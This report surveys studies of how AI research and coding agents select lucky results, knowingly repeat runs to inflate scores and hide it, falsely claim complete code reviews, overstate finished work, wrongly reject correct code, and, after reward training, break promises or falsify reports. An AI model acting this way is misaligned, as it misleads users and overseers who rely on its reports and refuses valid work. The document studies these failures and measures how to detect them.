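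No person decided which judge was right when the judges disagreed. The 16% pass rate is therefore one judge's rate under a strict rule and does not measure the share of honest papers. The ranking of the three groups has better support, though 30 papers are too few to confirm it for individual agents.

### Selection among real results

Selection is harder to find than misattribution because every number in the paper may be correct. Luo and colleagues looked for it in the part of each system that decides which experiment to develop or report. Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model to training data, use separate validation data to choose between models, and keep the test data for a final measurement. If they choose by test score instead, the chosen model's score will tend to be too high, because it scored best partly by luck.

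The researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. In each set, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed the test scores, giving the best candidate the lowest score and the worst candidate the highest. A system that chose by validation score would make the same choice either way.

Both systems chose differently when the scores were reversed. Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best validation score in 78.5% of trials with the original scores and 43.5% with the reversed ones. For AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82% to 31.5%. AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate with the original scores, but it did so in 49% of trials when that candidate had the best test score.

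This shows that test scores influence what the systems select, but it doesn't show how inflated the scores in their finished papers are. A large gap between validation and test scores is also unusual, and a careful researcher would probably investigate it before choosing any candidate. The systems could not investigate it in this experiment.

Agents can also introduce selection bias when they choose which datasets to test on. AI Scientist v2 was asked to choose four of 20 datasets for an experiment. When the instructions listed the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the scores were not listed. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were, which is a poor way to choose but does not favour good results.

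*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more recent test of much stronger models, InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way to train language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after the researchers allowed for slower training and removed gains from outside the task's scope. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, although it claimed one. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model during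 training). Its paper mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

This is direct evidence that the agent knowingly selected results, but it comes from a single research task, so it cannot show how common the practice is. The audit succeeded because the researchers had the transcripts. Readers could not have learned from Sol's paper that the agent had repeated its runs.

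### How much an agent can gain from noise

Suppose an agent trains the same model 20 times, changing only the random starting point, and the scores follow a bell curve. On average, the best score will be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean score is 70% and the standard deviation is one percentage point, an agent reporting only the best run will report almost 72%, on average, without having improved the model. The expected gain grows slowly with more runs, from 1.54 standard deviations for ten runs to 2.51 for a hundred.

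Picking the best of several runs matters most when the baseline gets fewer attempts. If a new method is exactly as good as the old one, and the agent compares the best of 20 runs of the new method with one run of the old, the new method will win 20 times out of 21, because each run is equally likely to be the best and only one uses the old method. An agent that works this way will report an improvement in about 95% of cases where there is none. Real improvements can raise that rate only slightly, so it will stay high and steady.

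Giving both methods 20 runs would bring that figure back to 50%, as it should be for two equal methods. The agent could also choose its best run and then repeat the same setup with new random starting points. If the chosen run was only lucky, the new average will fall back to 70%. A lucky starting point can produce a better model without making the method better, and an agent that reports a new method is making a claim about the method.

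Noise can also look like a series of advances. Imagine an agent that runs 100 equally good experiments and records each new best score. The first is a best by default. The second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of new bests is therefore:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

About 2.9 of the new bests come in the first ten experiments and only 0.7 in the last fifty, which have an even chance of containing none. These figures hold whether or not the results follow a bell curve, provided the experiments are independent, equally promising and never tie.

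An agent that had discovered nothing would produce a log in which new best results are common early and then become rare. A steady series of new bests needs another explanation. If 100 experiments were all equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the probability of at least one new best in every block of ten would be about one in 3.6 million. The agent may be making real progress, but it may also be gradually fitting its methods to the test data or running more and more trials that it leaves out of the log. Fresh test data would reveal the fitting, and a record of computing time could reveal the missing trials.

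### What the logs add

Luo and colleagues also measured how much an agent's full records help in detecting such problems. They assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| | Youden's index, paper only | Youden's index, with logs and code |
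|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Data leakage | −0.09 | 0.61 |
| Misuse of performance measures | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| Selection by test score | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| All four faults | 0.03 | 0.48 |

When given only the paper, the model flagged 47% of the projects with a fault and 44% of those without one, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two groups. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the others. The share of correct verdicts rose from 51% to 74%. The logs and code improved detection of every type of fault, but selection by test score remained the hardest to detect.

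A false-positive rate of 30% is still too high for automatic rejection. If one paper in ten had a fault, only about 22% of the papers flagged using full records would be faulty. Accuracy on real cases may also be lower than measured, because the researchers inserted some of the faults by hand and altered the logs to match. A newer model might do better, but no model can find an experiment that the agent left out of its records.

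### Missing comparisons

None of these audits applied the same checks to a similar set of papers by people. Human researchers also describe their code inaccurately, copy numbers from the wrong row and repeat experiments until one works. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that an automated check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. FabScore found at least one fabrication in a similar share of its papers (69 of 144), but the similarity means little because the psychology check only tested whether the statistics in each paper agreed with one another, while FabScore could read and run the code.

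A comparison with scientists' papers would be especially useful for the strict integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, because a scientist whose paper reported ten repetitions when the logs contained nine would fail it too. The 21 passes out of 135 show that most of the agents' papers need checking before anyone relies on them, but without a human pass rate they don't show that agents are less careful than scientists.

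Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come closer to a human comparison in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the graders may undervalue approaches that differ from their own. But the cases show why checking numbers is not enough, since a paper can describe working code and still leave its main question unanswered.

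The audits also don't show whether an agent would have reported just as much if there had been nothing to discover. No auditor gave the same agent two matching sets of research questions, one with something to find and one with nothing. About half of the problems in *Into the Unknown* were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, and nobody knew the answers in advance. The failure rates in these audits are not false-positive rates, because a paper with misattributed numbers may still reach the right conclusion, and a paper whose numbers all match the logs may report a lucky run.

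## Code review and bug hunting

With software, researchers can make the comparison that the audits of papers lacked, by giving an agent two versions of the same program, one that works and one with a fault they inserted. They can also settle many disputes by running the code. If an agent claims that a function crashes on an empty list, they can test it with an empty list. Null cases, where there is no fault to find, are harder to supply, because a program that passes all its tests may still contain faults that nobody has noticed.

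### Correct programs judged faulty

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five language models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. The models saw the task description and one solution, and had to decide without running anything whether the code met the description. With the shortest instructions, they had to answer only yes or no. With another set, they also had to explain their answer, and with the longest, they had to explain any "no" and then supply corrected code.

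The table gives results for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. A false positive here means rejecting a correct solution, which Jin and Chen call a false negative.

| | Correct code rejected, yes/no only | Correct code rejected, explanation and fix | Youden's index, yes/no only | Youden's index, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
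| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The longest instructions raised the false-positive rate of every model on all three sets of tasks. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects. On HumanEval, it slightly lowered the rate for Gemini and Mistral. With the longest instructions, GPT-4o caught the four faulty solutions it had missed with the short ones, but it also rejected 77 more correct solutions. If one function in twenty were faulty, about 16% of its rejections would be right with the short instructions and 7% with the long ones.

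Llama had a nearly flat report rate on MBPP, a larger set of simple Python tasks. When it had to explain its verdicts, it rejected 92% of the correct solutions and nearly all of the faulty ones, so the number of rejections was almost no guide to how much of the code was faulty.

The models had to give their verdict before explaining it, so writing the explanation probably didn't influence the verdict. The wording of the instructions seems to have shifted it, perhaps because two of the three steps in the longest instructions applied only to faulty code. Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In almost half, the models claimed a logic error, often without naming an input that would reveal it. In another 14%, they added a requirement that was not in the description.

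These are older models, and current ones may do better. Some task descriptions are also ambiguous, so a few rejections may reflect a reasonable reading of the task.

Jin and Chen propose a filter that uses the model's fix as evidence. When a model rejects a solution and supplies a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. The filter overturns the rejection if both versions pass and produce the same outputs, because the fix was unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, at most twice.

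With the filter, the average false-positive rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while detection hardly changed. On MBPP, Llama rejected 24% of correct solutions, down from 91%, and still caught 98% of the faulty ones. But the filter could use the benchmark's own tests, which correct solutions should pass by design. Projects that need a model's review are unlikely to have tests that good, so the gain in ordinary code is likely to be smaller.

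### How much of the code the agent read

An agent can also go wrong by leaving code unread. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench, in which agents are asked to review every file in a collection. The five collections include a billing service, a payments service awaiting release and a set of mathematical proofs, and each contains one to four planted defects. Every collection was small enough for the models to read in full, and agents were also asked to state what they had covered. A file counted as opened if the agent saw at least one line unique to it.

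In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of these runs, 80.4% were misleading. In about half of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in about a quarter it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Making agents divide the work among subagents improved coverage, but when gaps remained, the agents failed to disclose them in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

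Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. The false claim did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed more, 77%, but their users knew that files remained unread. These figures pool easy and hard collections, so part of the difference may come from which collections the agents tended to skim.

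Reading the relevant lines made most of the difference. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. If *c* is the share of defects whose lines the agent has read, its overall detection rate is roughly:

*p* = 0.832 × *c* + 0.018 × (1 − *c*)

By this formula, an agent that reads the code behind half the defects will detect about 42% of them. Even if it recognised every defect it read, it would detect only about 51%.

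A count of findings means little without a measure of what the agent examined. Suppose two audits each report four defects, one after reading 40 of a program's 200 files and the other after reading all 200 files of a different program. If the agents are equally good and the defects are evenly spread, the partly read program contains about five times as many defects. An agent that reads a similar amount of every program could therefore return a steady count from programs of very different sizes, even if all its findings were real. An auditor can detect this from the logs but not from the agent's summary. A list of opened files is only a minimum check, since 18% of the runs that opened every file covered less than half of the lines.

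Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to be demanding, so the rates do not describe routine reviews. They also measured missed defects but not false alarms.

Coding agents often misreport their work in everyday programming too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on an older version.

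Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the agent's log, guided by a list of common kinds of misreporting. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and 2% of the faithful ones, a Youden's index of 0.85. With only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model flagged 60% and 4% respectively, an index of 0.56. Detailed instructions therefore don't always make a reviewer too harsh. Yang and colleagues described what to compare with the log, whereas Jin and Chen asked the model to justify and repair. However, the researchers who wrote the list also labelled the claims, so part of FaithDetector's advantage may come from using their definitions.

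### False discoveries and false positives

Bug-hunting results often include a "false positive" figure that measures something other than false positives. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) shows the difference with BugGym, a test built on an unpublished role-playing game. Each of its 48 quests has one version with a planted bug and one without. The agent plays a quest and files a report when something looks wrong. A judge model with access to the source code and the list of planted bugs then evaluates each report.

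Maniar and Banatt tested four models, which found between 44% and 65% of the planted bugs. The models' *false discovery rate*, the share of reports that were false, was between 0% and 10.7%. Maniar and Banatt explain that they cannot calculate the false-positive rate because it requires null cases, and a quest without a planted bug may still contain an accidental one. Each model found between 3 and 11 accidental bugs.

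Gemini 4 Argon filed 56 reports, six of them false. If those six came from six different clean quests, and the clean quests really had no bugs, its false-positive rate would be 6 in 48, or 12.5%. If all six came from quests with a planted bug, the rate would be zero. The published totals don't separate the two versions of each quest, so they are consistent with either rate.

The difference matters when bugs are rarer than in BugGym, where half of the quests contain a planted bug. Suppose Argon has a false-positive rate of 12.5% and plays 1,000 quests, 50 of which contain a bug. It would find about 32 of the bugs and raise about 119 false alarms, so 79% of its reports would be false, compared with 11% in BugGym.

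The low rates in BugGym may be partly due to the task. Players can report only what they see happen, and the system attaches the game state and, where available, a screenshot to each report. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the four players, so it judged its own reports.

### What maintainers confirm

The maintainers of a real program know how many reported faults they have confirmed, even though nobody knows how many faults the program contains. The data-transfer program curl, which has perhaps 30 billion installations, has an unusually open record of such reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent much of 2025 complaining about worthless AI-written reports, and the project stopped paying for reports early in 2026. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how this had changed by April. Nearly every report involved AI, but most of the worthless ones had stopped, and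 the maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports.

*curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by late May, reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024. If the share of confirmed reports was about the same, the number of real vulnerabilities must have grown about as much as the number of reports. The number per release has varied, though. The project fixed 18 vulnerabilities in its June release, and Stenberg counted 9 in the next and 22 in the one after that. The dip was partly because the maintainers took July off and accepted no vulnerability reports that month.

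The share of reported vulnerabilities that maintainers confirm depends heavily on the claim they are checking, as two scans of curl with Anthropic's tools show. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code, and it listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source programs for security flaws, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which Stenberg reviewed in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

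| | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The OSS Scanner's false positive rate was 89% if only vulnerabilities count as true findings, and 9% if any real fault counts. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. About 43% of ordinary reports to curl in 2026 had also turned out to be bugs but not vulnerabilities. He also notes that the maintainers had become stricter about accepting low-severity vulnerabilities, so the fall in the confirmed share from about 15% in spring to 11% in this batch may reflect that change rather than worse reports.

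Company figures need the same care. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) gives a "false positive rate" of about 30% for Palo Alto Networks, which searched its own products with Mythos and two other models. This is presumably the share of findings that were false, since a company can't easily count the pieces of code that contain no flaw. The rate fell after the company trained the models on the systems they were searching.

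Published successes can also leave out errors that someone filtered out beforehand. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic reported 89% agreement between its contractors and Mythos on the severity of 198 findings, but did not report how often the unfiltered model flagged sound code.

### Well-tested and neglected code

If an agent's error rates stay the same, the share of its reports that maintainers confirm should fall as faults become rarer. Parts of curl's history fit this. Mythos found nothing in the most heavily tested parts of the program. In the preceding eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes, and Stenberg said new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find. He expects projects that nobody has yet scanned with AI to contain far more bugs. The audits by Momeu and Sen produced dozens of findings in one Rust package and one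 or two in another, which also shows that yields can differ greatly between programs.

A short list of bugs from one search is weak evidence that few remain. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a few weeks after Mythos had found one. An AISLE representative, commenting on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, said the company's tool had found six of curl's vulnerabilities after the Mythos scan. A reply objected that AISLE had been scanning curl for months, while Mythos apparently had a single attempt. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on the same code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, 2026 says the maintainers were treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

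The Mythos scan also shows the problem with coverage claims. Its report listed HTTP/2, a protocol for web transfers, among the areas covered and reported zero memory-safety vulnerabilities. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the OSS Scanner to find a serious memory-safety flaw in curl's HTTP/2 uploads. Unless someone introduced that flaw after May, the earlier scan missed it.

Even heavily tested software can yield many bugs. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* reports that security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 25 in January 2026 to about 65 a month in February and March, then to 423 in April. In February and March, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was using a new search pipeline with an older Claude model, which suggests that both the pipeline and Mythos contributed to the increase.

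Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (June 2026) separates finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. It concludes that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. The number of published vulnerabilities had jumped, but so had spending on finding them, and more searching can produce more discoveries without a better model. The result is clearer for exploit writing, which is easier to verify because a working exploit demonstrates the flaw it uses.

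These figures don't show whether maintainers confirm a larger share of findings in neglected code than in other code. Testing that would require running one agent with the same budget and instructions on both kinds of code, and having maintainers apply the same standard to each. The curl figures come from varying models, budgets and standards, and the Firefox figures count fixes but not the reports developers rejected.

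### Findings that someone can run

Mythos "confirmed" its five findings in curl by inspecting the source code again. The OSS Scanner supplied a *reproducer* with each finding, a small program that triggers the reported behaviour. The maintainers accepted 41 of the OSS Scanner's 45 findings as real faults of some kind, compared with two of the five from Mythos. This comparison is only suggestive because five findings are very few. Also, the three that the maintainers rejected described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, so reproducers might well have triggered that behaviour too.

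The general case for an executable check is stronger. A check helps when real findings pass it much more often than false ones. Agent B from the earlier example reported 45% of real effects and 40% of null cases. If it hunted for bugs at those rates, and 90% of its real findings and 5% of its false ones passed the check, its detection rate would fall to 40.5% and its false-positive rate to 2%. At a base rate of 5%, the share of its findings that are true would rise from 6% to about 52%. Its report rate, which stayed near 40% whatever it searched without the check, would rise from about 4% to 21% as the base rate went from 5% to 50%.

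A strict rule would discard some real faults because they are hard to trigger. The HTTP/2 flaw needed a malicious server to pause an upload, return part of a response and then reset the transfer. The researcher supplied a complete environment that reproduced the flaw, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours. Stenberg asks everyone who reports a vulnerability to include a reproducer, because otherwise the maintainers have to write one themselves.

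A reproducer shows that a program behaves a certain way, but not that the behavior is a bug. The patch suggested in one OSS Scanner finding would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned about. A check can also pass without testing the claim. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real application. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent reported that the plug-in should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Running a reproducer on both the original and the repaired program guards against some of these mistakes, since the failure should appear only in the original.

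An agent that must demonstrate each failure it reports can't keep its count up by argument alone, but it can still do so with trivial faults. Stenberg describes a stream of reports where AI models combine curl's options in ways no real user is likely to try, then present whatever goes wrong as a vulnerability. These failures are real, and a large program can produce an almost unlimited number of them.

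## How rarely AI proposes or accepts a negative result

A research agent can also produce findings steadily because it rarely considers that there may be nothing to find. The agent may overlook this possibility when it chooses hypotheses at the start of a project, and an AI judge may overlook it again when deciding which ideas to keep. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied both stages in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*.

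### Hypotheses that predict no effect

The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted the authors' hypotheses from each preprint and summarized the background, ending with the open question. The researchers then gave 26 models only these summaries. For each summary, every model proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. The researchers discarded summaries that came too close to the authors' own ideas.

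They then counted *substantive nulls*, hypotheses that predict no effect. The null hypothesis in a significance test does not count, because the researcher usually hopes to reject it. One research question was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over six months relates to their feelings about the opposing party. The authors expected no change, because partisan dislike rests on stable identities. GPT-4o proposed that seeing more opposing views would make people warmer towards the other side.

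Authors proposed a substantive null in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. The table gives the rates for some of the models in two samples of 10,000 papers.

| | Preprints with a null | 2026 journal articles with a null |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 1.03% | 1.01% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.32% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24% | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20% | 0.16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
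| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| o3 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| o1 | 0.01% | 0.00% |

When the authors had proposed a null, at least one model also did so in only 9.4% of cases, about five times the rate for all papers. The models therefore responded somewhat to the material, but their overall rate was very low.

The classifier that counted the nulls was 99.5% accurate on test examples. Even small errors could distort rates this low, but it can't often have mistaken the models' ordinary hypotheses for nulls, since it found a null from o1 for only one of 10,000 preprints.

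The wording of the task is a more serious concern. Bao and colleagues asked the models for "publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, and journals seldom publish nulls. Some of the questions, such as "How do androgen levels influence the development of gastric diseases?", also presuppose an effect, which gives a model little reason to propose a null. The authors also had knowledge and early results that the models lacked, but giving the models the paper's introduction did not systematically change how often they proposed a null, and a system that could search the web almost never proposed one. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

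### Why this differs from reporting false effects

An agent that never predicts a null result can still report honestly when it finds nothing. Suppose it proposes 100 effects, and its tests detect 80% of real effects and give a false positive in 5% of null cases. On average, it will report 12.5 findings if 10 of the effects are real and 42.5 if 50 are. Its report rate closely tracks the share of effects that are real, even though it predicted an effect every time.

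Agents can also accept a null when the question allows for one. Liu's commercial agents reported almost no false signals once they had a 5% rule. The rate at which agents propose null hypotheses therefore can't be used as a measure of their false-positive rate, or vice versa.

The hypotheses an agent chooses still affect what it can learn. To show that an effect is absent, a study needs enough data to rule out any effect large enough to matter. An agent that never plans for this may collect too little data to support a negative conclusion.

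### Judges that give most ideas similar marks

To test AI as a judge, Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from their own preprints. The scientists scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the web then rated the hypotheses on the same scales.

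The scientists often gave weak ideas very low marks, while the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the judges to give clearly poor ideas a 1 and clearly excellent ideas a 9 raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any of the three scales.

Some of this disagreement may come from the scientists, who knew that AI had written the hypotheses and may have judged them more harshly for it. One person's opinion is also a noisy standard. In a separate set of conference reviews, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. But a model trained on the scientists' ratings picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time, so the ratings contain a pattern that the AI judges missed.

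The judges matched the scientist's preference more often when they compared two ideas directly (53% to 61% of the time) than when the researchers inferred a preference from separate ratings (30% to 55%). The figures below 50% probably reflect ties, since a judge that gives two ideas the same rating expresses no preference. But the judges' choices in direct comparisons changed when the researchers reworded the same question.

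If a judge gives weak and strong ideas similar marks, a pipeline's acceptance rate could stay steady even as the quality of its ideas changes. This is an inference, as Bao and colleagues did not run such a pipeline. Suppose a system develops every idea that its judge rates 6 or higher, and the judge passes 90% of strong ideas and 80% of weak ones. If the share of strong ideas rises from 10% to 50%, the acceptance rate rises only from 81% to 85%. With a judge that passes 70% of strong ideas and 10% of weak ones, it would rise from 16% to 40%. A stricter cut-off would reduce the number of accepted ideas but would not improve their quality much unless the judge ranked them well. The closely bunched review scores of the FARS papers may be an example of weak and strong work receiving similar marks.

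AI judges also seem to favour AI ideas on novelty. DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.3 and the authors' hypotheses 6.2, while Gemini gave them 6.7 and 4.4. The authors' hypotheses scored slightly higher on feasibility and probability, but the difference was not significant.

AI judges are sometimes too strict. The models that Jin and Chen tested as code reviewers rejected at least a quarter of correct solutions to one set of tasks.

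### A literature short of negative results

Models may propose few null results because they learn from a literature that contains few. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Of the articles that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts, while over 90% highlighted significant results. Briggs and colleagues estimate that a significant result is 10 to 100 times as likely to be published as a null one.

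In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 standard papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues consider weaker publication bias and fewer false positives in Registered Reports a plausible part of the explanation. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons with smaller gaps, one with 79% positive results in ordinary studies and 64% in preregistered ones, and another with 66% and 48%. Both combined Registered Reports with studies that only had a plan registered in advance, which could narrow the gap.

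Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a measure of this distortion called the *null result gap*:

Δ = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

Chauhan assumes that psychology papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful. A project that repeated 100 psychology studies replicated about 36% of them, so the gap between these rates is 0.56. The estimated gap is 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. The drug discovery estimate is based partly on an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies, which succeeded for 11. Chauhan calls these order-of-magnitude estimates. They also rely on counting failed replications as evidence that the original claims were false, although a replication can fail for other reasons.

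The null result gap measures how much a literature exaggerates its success, not how many null results it contains. A field that published only true positive results would have a gap of zero but give a model no null results to learn from. Chauhan also argues that AI systems could amplify the bias by a factor of 2.18 as they retrieve papers, write about them and review the results. That figure is the product of three assumed factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), not a measurement of any system.

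The literature can't fully explain the shortage. If models reproduced what they had read, they would propose nulls about as often as human authors do, but even the highest model rates in the table are only about a third of the human rates. Bao and colleagues suggest that models lose rare patterns when they compress their training text. The request for publishable ideas could also have made nulls less common.

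The shortage of negative results in the literature may be growing. Bao and colleagues examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 and found that the share of abstracts without a null statement had been falling but rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Other changes in research could explain the rise. AI editing alone probably does not, because the rate of null statements stayed the same when Claude Opus 5.5 polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

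### Training on human approval

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which may reward agreeable and optimistic ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, suspect that this explains why agents consistently reported success despite clear failures in four attempts to automate machine-learning research. Three of the attempts failed. One agent would call its work the first of its kind, whatever the results. The paper also gives a simpler partial explanation, which is that the agents evaluating experiments relied on earlier agents' reports instead of the raw logs. Four attempts are too few to determine which explanation matters more.

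Bao and colleagues tested whether training models to follow instructions suppresses nulls. They compared three small *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions later trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71% and 91% fewer nulls than their base models, but the trained version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more.

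The researchers conclude that there is no consistent pattern. This is evidence against human approval being the cause in every model, but large drops in two of the three models suggest that later training matters for some. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of approval, because instruction training also teaches models many other things.

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model but gave R1 much more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. R1 proposed a null result for five of the 10,000 preprints, and V3 for 20. The models differ in other ways too, so this only suggests that the extra training may have made R1 less likely to propose nulls.

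### Reward for apparent success

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't fully check the work, a report of work that only looks successful may score as high as a report of work that succeeded.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the best experimental evidence for this mechanism. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.

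In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The two copies of an early version behaved similarly. With a late version, whether the model stayed honest depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

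The researchers changed the models' beliefs directly, so the causal evidence for this explanation is stronger than for the other two. But it comes from one training run, and neither test involved research findings or null hypotheses. The evidence is more relevant to how agents report failure than to which hypotheses they propose. The effect can also make a model more honest, if the model believes that graders reward it for admitting failure.

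Experience with deployed models fits this account. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold incomplete work, mostly on tasks that were large or hard to check. When he asked whether a model had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. He blames poor incentives in reinforcement learning, but says he is speculating from personal experience. Smyth and colleagues cite both works as background to their finding that agents claim to have completed reviews when they had not.

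Yang and colleagues cite a project called Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a simulator learned to add assurances of success that raised a judge's scores without making its output more accurate. They recommend scoring an agent's report separately from its task, so that an agent that fails and admits it can still earn full marks for reporting. They warn that agents might learn to evade an imperfect checker. Nobody has yet tested whether separate scoring makes reports more honest without slowing progress on the tasks.

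## Statistical tests for too little variation

An auditor who has an agent's weekly counts, but no logs or answer key, can still test whether the counts are more even than chance would make them. The usual statistic is the *index of dispersion*, which is the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by the mean. For *n* counts *x*ᵢ with mean *m*:

*D* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)² / *m*

If findings arrive independently at a constant average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. *D* then roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is *n* − 1. Most analysts look at the upper tail, because a large *D* means events come in bursts or their rate changes. The test for a suspiciously steady agent uses the lower tail, which gives the probability of counts at least as even as those observed.

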